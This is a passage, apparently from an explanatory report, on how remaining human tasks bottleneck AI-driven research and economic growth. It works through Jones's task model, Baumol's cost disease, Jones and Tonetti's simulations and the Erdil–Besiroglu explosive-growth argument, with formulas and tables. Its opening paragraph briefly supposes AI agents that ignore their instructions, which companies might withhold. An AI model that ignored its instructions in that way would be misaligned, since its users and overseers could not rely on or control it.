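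Caution by AI companies could delay automation worldwide, because only a few of them make the most capable models. If they all withheld agents that ignore instructions, no country could get those agents by relaxing its laws. Competition would normally push one of the companies to release them, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if unsafe AI costs its users more than it earns them, companies will withhold it out of self-interest, without any agreement between governments. The delay would last until someone built agents that kept to their instructions.

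## How much do the remaining human tasks slow discovery?

People will probably keep doing some research tasks for years, because AI can't do them or because a law or a patient requires a person. How much these tasks slow discovery depends on how many there are and how far a laboratory can compensate by doing its other tasks better. In 2025, the economist Benjamin Jones built a model of research that quantifies both.

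### The equation

In the simplest idea production function, progress depends on a single quantity of research effort. Jones divides that effort into tasks:

Ż = ζ × Z^φ × [∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the energy a battery holds or the survival of cancer patients, and Ż is how fast it rises. ζ (zeta) is a constant. As before, φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The expression in brackets is a kind of average over all the research tasks. Each task has a number j between 0 and 1, and r(j) is how much of that task gets done.

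In Jones's model, people can do every task, with the same productivity H at each. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do a share γ (gamma) of the tasks. They may be far better at some tasks than at others, and Jones summarises their productivity in an average, M. A research team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible, and uses a machine wherever one gets more done per dollar than a person would.

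The exponent θ (theta) sets how strong the bottlenecks are. If θ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average, and extra work on one task fully makes up for less on another. As θ falls, the least-done tasks count for more, and at minus infinity only the least-done task counts. θ is the same exponent as ρ in the earlier example of design and installation, so the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − θ). Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which means σ = 0.5.

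### A project that takes twelve months

With θ = −1, we can think of research as a series of steps whose times add up to the length of the project. Suppose a project takes 12 months, and the laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people, roughly the split that Jones takes from US and OECD statistics. If the laboratory has divided its budget to finish as quickly as possible, each group of tasks has the same share of the time as it has of the budget, so the machine tasks take four months and the human tasks take eight.

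If the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the four months those tasks take would drop to zero. The laboratory would also no longer need to spend a third of its budget on machines, so it could hire 1.5 times as many people, who would finish the human tasks in 5.3 months instead of eight. The project would be 2.25 times as fast as before.

The same reasoning gives Jones's other results:

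| Tasks that become instant | Months left before moving the money | Months left after moving the money | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All present machine tasks | 8 | 5.3 | 2.25 times |
| Half of the present machine tasks | 10 | 8.3 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 6 | 3 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 0.8 | 0.05 | 225 times |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because much of laboratories' non-staff spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. Better AI does not make a particle accelerator cheaper. The 225 in the last row is unrealistic for the same reason as the first row, since it assumes that every instrument becomes infinitely good along with the AI. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, automating 90% of the human tasks speeds up research by about 18 times.

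A speed-up of 1.44 times would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make living standards about 50 times as high after 150 years. At 1.8%, they would be about 15 times as high.

### Why a tenfold speed-up takes about half of the human tasks

Suppose the tasks that AI cannot do originally took a share s of a project's time, and therefore the same share of its money. If AI makes everything else instant and free, those tasks get the whole budget, which makes them 1/s times as fast. The project then takes a fraction s² of its original time.

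For a tenfold speed-up, s² can be at most one tenth, so s can be at most 0.32. Human tasks originally took two thirds of the time. People can therefore keep at most 0.32 ÷ 0.67, or about 47%, of their tasks, and AI has to take over the other 53%. More capable AI can't lower the 53%, because AI's tasks already take no time.

Above the threshold, taking over more tasks greatly reduces how good the machines have to be. This table assumes, as Jones does, that machines do half of all research tasks to begin with:

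| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Improvement in machine productivity needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | no improvement is enough |
| 60% | about 116 times |
| 80% | about 11 times |
| 100% | about 4.4 times |

Jones reads rounder figures of 100 and 10 off his graph for the two middle rows. Even the last row requires some improvement, because if machines took over every task but gave no better value for money than they do now, research would be only 2.25 times as fast.

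"Half of human tasks" here means the tasks that account for half of what laboratories spend on researchers, rather than half the number of tasks. A task counts only if no person has to do any of it. Anthropic classified none of its AI research as work that Claude does without a person, so the 26% that Claude led in August 2026 does not count towards the 53%.

The threshold is also higher if some machines don't improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other machines stay the same, AI has to take over about 78% of the human tasks. And new tools can create new work for people. Jones mentions a discussion of his paper in which the economist Bronwyn Hall looks at particle physics, where computers transformed some of the main tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. An AI that could do half of today's human tasks might do a smaller share of the tasks that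 exist once laboratories use it.

### A tenfold speed-up may not last

All these multiples apply only at first. The effect fades as the additional discoveries make the next ones harder to find, at a rate that depends on φ. Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at −2.1 for the whole economy. At that value, if technology had been growing by a steady 1% a year and research suddenly became ten times as productive, growth would jump to 10%, then fall to 5% within about four years and to 3% within ten. Technology would end up about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

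Computer hardware, for which the same economists estimated φ at 0.8, would end up 100,000 times as advanced. So a field's long-run gain may depend more on φ than on the size of the initial speed-up. A single improvement in AI would not sustain even the modest rise to 2.6% growth for 150 years. The AI would have to keep improving or keep taking over more tasks.

### Is θ really −1?

The most direct evidence comes from research teams. If two researchers' usual work scores 10 and 90 on some measure of quality, and their joint work typically scores 50, θ is 1. If their joint work typically scores 18, θ is −1, and the weaker partner largely determines the result. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones used this general approach to estimate θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Jones, it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical field.

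These estimates come from differences between people, but Jones applies them to machines. He argues that the same principles hold, which is true in his model because θ describes how tasks fit together, whoever does them. But a weak colleague can hold back a team in ways other than doing tasks badly, such as persuading the others to pursue a poor question. Researchers also choose whom they work with, and a leading scientist may pick a modest topic for a paper with a beginner in order to train her. In both cases, the team data would make bottlenecks look stronger than they are.

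The opposite error is also plausible, because tasks that need different kinds of workers may be harder to substitute for each other than tasks that colleagues divide among themselves. A good statistician can often redo a colleague's faulty analysis, but an AI without a robot can't fill in for a missing laboratory technician.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, compared people with machines directly. They used US data from 1968 to 2019, with patent applications as the measure of output, and estimated an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research labour and research capital. This corresponds to a θ between about −0.4 and −0.25. Bottlenecks still exist at those values, but they are much weaker. Putting these elasticities into Jones's formula, with everything else as before, gives:

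| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up if machines become infinitely good at their present tasks | Human tasks AI must take over for a tenfold speed-up, if it is infinitely good | The same, if machines become 100 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 times | 53% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 3.9 times | 25% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 7.6 times | 5% | 32% |

So the claim that AI must take over half of the human tasks depends heavily on θ. With an elasticity of 0.8, an infinitely good AI would have to take over hardly any human tasks. But no AI will be infinitely good. A hundredfold improvement is more plausible, and the last column varies much less than the one before it. Even in the most favourable case, AI would then have to take over about a third of the human tasks.

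The estimate by Growiec and colleagues may also be too high for this purpose. Between 1968 and 2019, laboratories moved many tasks from people to machines. In Jones's model this is a rise in γ, but in data on total spending it can look as if machines and people had always been easy to substitute for each other. Patent applications are a crude measure as well, because a trivial invention counts the same as an important one.

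### What faster computers tell us

Jones also appeals to Amdahl's law from computer science. If a program spends 90% of its running time on steps that can be made instant, the whole program can run at most ten times as fast, because the other 10% still takes as long as before. The speed of the program is a harmonic average of the speeds of its parts, which is the case θ = −1. The law applies to a fixed series of steps with no money moved between them. For the 12-month project, it would give a speed-up of 1.5 rather than 2.25 when the machine tasks become instant. The law makes θ = −1 a natural choice for work done in sequence, but researchers often do several tasks at once or change the order, so we can't use it to determine θ for a real laboratory.

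The history of computing provides a rougher test. In an April 2026 talk recorded in the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones said that the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades, while total factor productivity has roughly tripled. Even that tripling looks high, since at the recent American rate of 0.8% a year, productivity would have risen by only about half. Another economist, Charles Jones, makes a similar comparison in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

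These figures rule out the idea that computing easily replaces everything else, but they don't show that θ is as low as −1. If θ is 0, better computing has no ceiling on its effect. But if computing has a weight of only 3% in the economy, a 10^17-fold improvement multiplies output by just 10^(17 × 0.03), or about three. Either strong bottlenecks or a small role for computers could therefore explain the history.

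Benjamin Jones replies that computers are everywhere, but his examples from research are better evidence because machines do a large part of the work there. A statistics program can run a regression with a million observations in seconds, while an economist would need a lifetime to do it by hand. If θ were 0 and such calculations had a weight of 20%, a millionfold improvement would have made economics progress 16 times as fast. Jones doubts it has sped up even tenfold, although he admits it is hard to know how to measure this. He also points out that astronomers still don't understand dark matter, despite having superb telescopes.

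But before computers, economists asked questions that needed smaller calculations, so the improvement on the work they actually did was much less than a millionfold. The remaining questions may also have become harder, which would hide a real speed-up. Overall, the evidence supports a θ below zero much better than any particular value.

### When the machines need machines

AI might eventually take over every human task in AI research. The most likely bottleneck would then be computing power for experiments, although the AI might need fewer experiments if it designed them better.

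Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labor was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing.

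However, companies also trained larger and larger models over those years, and an experiment on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers don't help unless companies also run more experiments.

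The data are too limited to show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. That ratio comes from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and suggests that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. Using AI workers in place of people would make the experiment cheaper. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both would be cheaper still.

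### The second bottleneck

Even if AI makes some fields of research ten times as fast, the economy has to combine their results with those of slower fields. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Jones and Tonetti assume the same kind of limit in their model of the whole economy, where total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

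Suppose people initially divide their spending equally between two groups of products, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. AI raises productivity growth in the first group from 2% to 20% a year, while the second stays at 2%. Overall growth starts at 11%. As the first group gets cheaper, its share of spending falls to 31% after ten years, and overall growth falls to about 7.5%. After 20 years, its share is 16% and overall growth is about 5%, even though the first group's productivity is still growing 20% a year.

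Health is similar. A patient cured of cancer may die of heart disease a few years later, so a large rise in life expectancy requires progress against many diseases at once.

In Jones's account, the fields affect each other only when the economy combines their results. But research in one field can also speed up research in another, as faster computers did for the study of proteins. The 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues includes such effects, which weaken the second bottleneck, but only to the extent that the slow field depends on what the fast one produces.

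### Pure mathematics and drug development

Jones's model leaves the most room for AI in mathematics. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that perhaps 90% of the bottleneck there is deep thinking and routine mathematical work, and that AI could plausibly make the field ten times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same tenfold limit when 90% of the time disappears. If all the mathematicians could move to the remaining tenth of the work, Jones's formula would give a hundredfold speed-up.

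The true figure is probably closer to ten, because the remaining work includes judging proofs like those in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and mathematicians who specialize in other areas can't easily help with that.

For drugs, even the lower figures in Jones's model may be too high, because the model assumes that a laboratory can speed up any task by spending more on it. In the earlier example of a 33-month clinical trial, more spending could not shorten the 12 months of follow-up. Amodei expects delays of this kind to remain even when intelligence is no longer scarce. Without a faster test of whether the drug works, the trial can be at most 2.75 times as fast.

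A company could still run ten trials at once if it found ten times as many patients. Ten times as many drugs might then reach the market each year, even though each one took as long as before.

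## How much would remaining human tasks slow the whole economy?

A laboratory can hire more people for the tasks that AI can't do, but across a whole economy those people have to come from the existing workforce. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that work whose productivity hardly grows becomes more expensive relative to other work. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Factory wages have risen with output, and musicians' pay has to keep up or they will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, also applies to nursing, teaching and haircuts.

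Cost disease slows growth if people keep buying these services as they become more expensive. Their spending then shifts towards industries whose productivity barely improves, as in the earlier example of two groups of products.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. As Charles Jones (2025) summarises their result, growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however good we become at everything else. Automation could therefore continue for a very long time without growth speeding up. Each newly automated task raises the share of income that goes to machines, but better machines make the tasks they already do cheaper, which lowers that share. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later showed that the two effects can balance and leave growth steady. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included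 the spread of electricity, engines and computers.

### Automating goods, ideas or both

How much people slow growth also depends on whether they are still needed to make goods, find ideas, or both. Simple versions of the growth models show why Trammell and Korinek expect more growth from automating production alone than from automating research alone.

If machines make all the goods, output is A × K, as in the earlier example of the fully automated economy, and output keeps growing even if technology stops improving.

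If machines do all the research while a fixed number of people are still needed to make the goods, better technology makes the economy richer, so it can afford more research machines. Research effort then rises in proportion to the level of technology, A, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^φ. With φ at −2.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, each doubling of technology divides that rate by 2^2.1, or about 4.3. If automated laboratories raised the rate to 10% a year, it would fall to 2.3% by the time technology had doubled.

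If machines do both, growth keeps accelerating even when φ is −2.1, because ideas becoming harder to find only delays the acceleration.

In all these cases, machines do every task in production, every task in research, or both. AI is likely to spend years doing most tasks in each, but not all.

### What would infinite software be worth?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They first ask how much output would rise if AI became infinitely good at a fixed set of tasks and nothing else changed.

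In the formula used earlier for design and installation, output raised to the power ρ is a sum with one term for each group of tasks, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. In a competitive economy, each term makes up the same fraction of the sum as its tasks make up of total costs. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term for a group of tasks shrinks to zero as the amount of that work becomes infinite. If those tasks had a share s of costs, what remains is

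(new output)^ρ = (1 − s) × (old output)^ρ

and therefore

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti start from the two thirds of output that goes to labour and suppose that AI takes over half of it, so s is one third. They also consider an AI that does everything except a last 5%. The formula gives these multiples of present output:

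| Elasticity (σ) | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Infinite amounts of all but 5% (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, doing a third of the economy's work infinitely well would make the economy only 19% richer. (They print 18%, but their formula gives 19%.) Gains for software are small at every elasticity in the table. In the last column, the same AI could make the economy less than four times as rich or thousands of times as rich, depending on the elasticity.

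Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from a review of many studies that measured how easily capital replaces labour. Two other recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that even these figures are upper limits, because they include the effect of firms handing whole tasks over to machines, which the model counts separately as automation. They also note that the share of national income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect a fall like this if computing were a poor substitute for everything else.

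The formula also keeps everyone in their present job, so it omits whatever displaced workers could add by moving to the remaining tasks. And it assumes that software will do only the tasks it does today. If cheap code let machines take over some of an accountant's or a dispatcher's work, that would count in the model as automating additional tasks, which matters far more than doing already automated tasks better.

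### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti use American data from 1950 to 2023 to estimate how much past growth depended on machines taking over more tasks. They split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + (machines' share of income × machines' lead over people)

In the private business sector, TFP grew by 1.2% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it would have fallen by at least 0.1% a year if machines had improved no faster at their tasks than people did at theirs. They estimate that machines improved faster by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Because machines received 35% of income on average, this lead contributed nearly 1.3 points, slightly more than all of TFP growth.

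The paper then models a case in which machines kept improving at the same pace but never took over any task that people still did in 1950. At least 87% of later TFP growth disappears. Machines would have made their existing tasks so cheap that the machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, whereas it actually rose to 42%. Further improvements would then have added almost nothing. This is Baumol's disease again, with the unautomated tasks holding back growth.

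The 87% depends on the elasticity, σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5. A figure of 134% would mean that productivity had declined.

It depends even more on how fast automation actually happened, which Jones and Tonetti estimated using ChatGPT. They had it list tasks that were essential to each industry throughout the period, then estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate that would halve them every 41 years.

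If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and baseline growth could explain nearly all of the rise in productivity. Machines might still have had a large lead, but the data would no longer show it. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the main weakness in their results. That version attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to continued automation. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed about half of overall economic growth to automation.

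So we can be more confident in the direction of the finding than in its size. If machines had only woven cloth, a faster loom would have done little for the economy as a whole, and we should expect the same of AI that is limited to a few kinds of work.

### Three ways it could end

What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases:

- **Machines eventually do everything.** Output then depends only on machines, which can build more machines and also improve, so growth explodes.
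- **People always do some tasks.** If 5% of tasks never pass to machines, output eventually depends only on how much of that work people can do. Growth falls to the rate at which they get better at it, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.
- **The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.** Growth may explode or settle at a steady rate, depending on how fast the share shrinks and how much each new idea helps to find and apply the next.

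An economy in which some tasks always require people could therefore become very rich and still end up growing more slowly than it does today. Jones and Tonetti got their 0.5% figure by introspection. They guess that a graduate today is hardly any better at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate was in 1950.

They suggest that people may keep some work for at least several decades, such as comforting a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

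### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti simulate the economy from 2020 onwards to see how quickly this might happen. In their model, output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both factories and laboratories. They assume that ideas get harder to find at roughly the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated. They run the simulation twice, once with machines improving as fast as they have across American business since 1950, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

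| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | income 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite income shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

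In the slower simulation, the three long-run cases look the same for 75 years. Whether people keep 3% of tasks forever makes no visible difference this century, because they still do far more than 3%. Part of the small acceleration also has little to do with AI, because it comes from Jones and Tonetti's assumption that an unexplained drag of 0.6 points a year in the historical data will slowly fade.

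The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at about twice its actual rate, so the boom it describes should have begun by now. If machines in general began to improve that fast only in the late 2020s, the explosion would come closer to 2070. It would still take about 40 years, because people keep doing essential tasks until near the end.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the whole loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (capital phi). Suppose total output rises by 1%. The economy can then pay for more research and more machines, which eventually raise output per person by Φ%. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth sets off a larger one. If it is below 1, growth per person approaches a steady rate of

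Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. The faster simulation has a Φ of 2.06. In the slower one, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, which gives an eventual growth rate of 19% a year. So even the cautious simulation leads to extremely fast growth if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, though only in the distant future. The result also needs a growing population. With n at 0.5% the eventual rate would be 9.5%, and with a constant population it would be zero.

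A Φ of 0.95 is very close to the threshold of 1. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, Φ would pass 1 if machines had been taking over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%. ChatGPT's estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish these rates, so we can't tell from the model whether past trends lead to an explosion. In the model, the start is slow on either side of the threshold.

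Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, showed slightly faster growth. The 13% gain in income became 15%. In the faster simulation, where all machines follow Moore's law, the highest growth rate he marked rose from 9.6% to 13%, a rate the blog Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. According to the same blog, the newer model uses an elasticity of 0.2. At that value, infinitely good cognitive work would raise output by only 11%.

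For comparison, Jones and Tonetti cite two 2024 estimates of how much AI would add to TFP growth over the following decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his choices of data and estimated 0.7. Both estimates were made before AI agents could do long software tasks.

Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he expects the change to take 30 years rather than five. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar lesson from his essay and adds that AI may greatly improve health in the meantime.

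### Is the past a fair guide to AI?

Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in this model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey thinks the model measures past automation well but is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to break with the past.

One of his objections is that nobody in the model can aim research at a bottleneck, because each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. In practice, a task that holds up the whole economy becomes very expensive, and anyone who automates it stands to make a fortune. This is a real gap in the model, but its importance is uncertain. Companies had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. The objection works only if AI makes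 it easier to aim research at bottlenecks than it used to be.

Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human population. A company that buys a new loom still needs people for everything except weaving, but a digital worker could move from bookkeeping to contract law as soon as it was good enough at it. If AI spreads between tasks like this, human tasks could disappear in large groups, and a rate of 1.7% a year would be a poor guide to how fast they disappear. Evidence from software and office work fits this idea better than evidence from factories, where each robot in the carmakers' trials was still learning one or two jobs.

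Another of his points weakens the case for the most pessimistic of the three outcomes. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and better machines never make a person better at a human task. But an electrician rewiring an old house could work faster with an AI that had studied the wiring through a camera. If such help made people 2% better each year at the tasks they kept, long-run growth would settle at 2% rather than 0.5%.

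Coey's remaining objections are that AI might make it easier to build on earlier discoveries, which would raise φ, and that the model can't represent AI that improves AI because it has only one kind of idea. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues separate software research from other fields, and their simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Both teams accept that bottlenecks exist, so the gap between six years and forty shows how much the result depends on a model's structure. Coey acknowledges that such changes are much easier to suggest than to build into a working model.

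Bayesian Investor disagrees mainly about timing and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because general-purpose robots should be able to do physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they contain almost nothing about AI that can learn many different tasks. Later, the bottlenecks would be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

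The post also claims that the slow growth in the paper comes almost entirely from the low elasticity and hardly at all from the rate of automation. The two simulations contradict this. With the same elasticity, faster machines alone bring infinite income within about 40 years, while the slower simulation has growth of 2.5%. This supports the post's broader case, since it makes the arrival of capable robots even more important. But the post's evidence for when they will arrive is weak. It cites METR's time horizons, which measure work on a computer, and asserts without support that the trend carries over to physical tasks. In 2026 the humanoid robots in car plants were still slower than people and often stopped when a part was out of place.

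Views differ on whether growth needs the last human tasks. Bayesian Investor accepts that people may keep jobs in nursing and sport but doubts that either would stop an industrialist from expanding. Restrepo would probably call much of this work supplementary. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, assume in their model that every task is essential, including professional sport. Both views can be partly right. If people spend most of their income on human care and entertainment, measured growth will slow, as Baumol predicted, while the output of robots and power stations could keep doubling every year or two.

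Economists had a similar argument before these models existed. Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated explosive growth in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023. Clancy was sceptical, largely because he expected some tasks to be hard to automate, while Besiroglu stressed the increasing returns that would follow once AI could substitute for workers. Benjamin Jones, who had helped to apply Baumol's idea to AI, reviewed Davidson's report in 2021, and his later work differs from Davidson's most on bottlenecks. Davidson answers the bottleneck objection by saying that his forecast of explosive growth assumes human-level AI. If AI can do every task at no greater cost than a person, people won't hold up any essential task, except those that law or preference reserves for them.

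That answer is sound for the world Davidson describes, but it leaves open how fast the economy would grow on the way there. A later paper by Besiroglu and Erdil offers one estimate for the case where a quarter of all work stays human and σ is one third. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinite machine output would then only double total output. Erdil and Besiroglu get an eightfold rise because they also let displaced workers move into the remaining human work.

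## Can fast automation overcome the human tasks that remain?

Erdil and Besiroglu's eightfold rise in output assumes that people still do a quarter of all work. If people did only a twentieth, the same calculation would let output rise 89-fold. The main reply to the bottleneck argument is therefore that, although people limit output as long as they keep any essential task, the limit rises as their share of the tasks shrinks. Growth could be explosive while people still had work to do, if their share shrank fast enough.

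### A ceiling that moves

In the simplest version, L people start out doing every task in the economy, spread evenly, and output is L. Machines then take over a share α of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. Everyone moves to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L ÷ (1 − α) of human work instead of L. When σ is below 1, the terms for unlimited work shrink to zero, as before, which leaves

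(output)^ρ = (1 − α) × (L ÷ (1 − α))^ρ

Because ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the ceiling on output is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves that no other way of dividing up the work produces more than this. With 95% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 0.05^(−2) × L, or 400 times the starting output. A factor of 20 comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, so if output of those tasks stayed the same, the gain would be only 20 times.

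| Elasticity (σ) | Ceiling if nobody moves | Ceiling if everyone moves | Years of 30% growth before reaching the higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times | 16 |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times | 23 |
| 0.7 | about 1,100 times | about 22,000 times | 38 |

The formula also shows how fast automation has to be for the ceiling to rise by 30% a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling quadruples each time the human share halves, so the share has to halve about every five years. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, the share in American business has been halving every 41 years, which raises the ceiling by only 3.4% a year. AI would have to take over tasks about eight times as fast as machines have since 1950, or about eleven times as fast if the elasticity is 0.3.

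The pattern of automation matters as well as its average speed. If machines take over the same proportion of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises at a steady rate. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if machines instead take over the same number of tasks each year, growth starts slowly and then explodes, because each newly automated task is a larger share of what is left. If machines took over 1% of the original tasks each year and the elasticity were 0.5, the ceiling would rise by 2% in the first year and 4% in the fifty-first, and would rise by 30% in a year only once people had just 8% of the tasks left.

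Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023. Those two figures alone can't tell us whether machines took over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year or the same number of tasks. People will still have nearly 10% of the tasks in 2064 if the fraction stays constant, but none by the early 2050s if the number does.

Erdil and Besiroglu regard slow automation as one of the better objections to explosive growth. If output took 80 years to rise 10,000-fold, it would grow by an average of only 12% a year, so the rise could happen without explosive growth. They doubt it would take that long. In 2023 they thought the longest plausible gap between AI's first large effects on the economy and full automation was 30 to 40 years, and a 10,000-fold rise over 35 years averages 30% a year. This reasoning assumes that machines can eventually do the last tasks.

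### Can people move that fast?

Moving people contributes the full factor of 20 only if displaced workers are as good at the remaining work as those who already do it. With 95% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, the ceiling falls from 400 times to 210 if displaced workers are half as productive as existing workers, and to 58 if they are a tenth as productive. It also falls to 58 if only a tenth of them move and those who do are fully productive.

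How close people could get to 400 depends on what work is left. Many office workers could learn to serve in a café within weeks, but learning to wire a building safely takes years. If the remaining task is choosing which battery chemistry to pursue, adding a thousand people with poor judgement may not help at all.

Faster automation also makes it harder for workers to move to the remaining tasks. If the human share halves every five years, half of all workers have to change tasks in each five-year period. Someone who spends four years training as an electrician might find soon afterwards that robots can do the job, and people who expect this may not start the training. When the share halves every 41 years, much of the adjustment can happen as older workers retire and younger ones choose different jobs.

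AI could shorten the training. If it directed people's physical work, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, a beginner might do some of an electrician's work on the first day. Such direction wouldn't help where the law requires a licence, or where a customer wants a person because of what that person knows. Moving people would therefore bring a gain, but in this example it is at most 20 and could be much smaller during a fast transition.

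### How much machine work is enough?

The ceiling also assumes unlimited machine work. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated human workers, roughly 3% of the human workforce. Companies have installed a lot of hardware since then, but the supply is still far from unlimited. This table shows output as a multiple of what people would produce alone, calculated using Tadepalli's formula for limited machine work with an elasticity of 0.5.

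| Machine work (human workforce = 1) | 50% of tasks automated | 95% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 87 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 294 | 926 |
| unlimited | 4 | 400 | 10,000 |

When half the tasks are automated, adding machines soon stops helping. If machines can do nine times as much work as people, raising the share of tasks automated from 95% to 99% adds nothing, because there isn't enough machine work to cover the extra tasks. Fast growth requires machines to take over more tasks and do far more work.

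### Two conditions for an acceleration in AI research

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, applies the same reasoning to AI research. He asks whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the stock of computers stayed fixed and all the additional AI labour came from better software. He calls such acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

Many earlier models treated units of research effort as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks, with an elasticity of 0.61 between them. In his model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing. Doing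 the tasks better also counts as efficiency.

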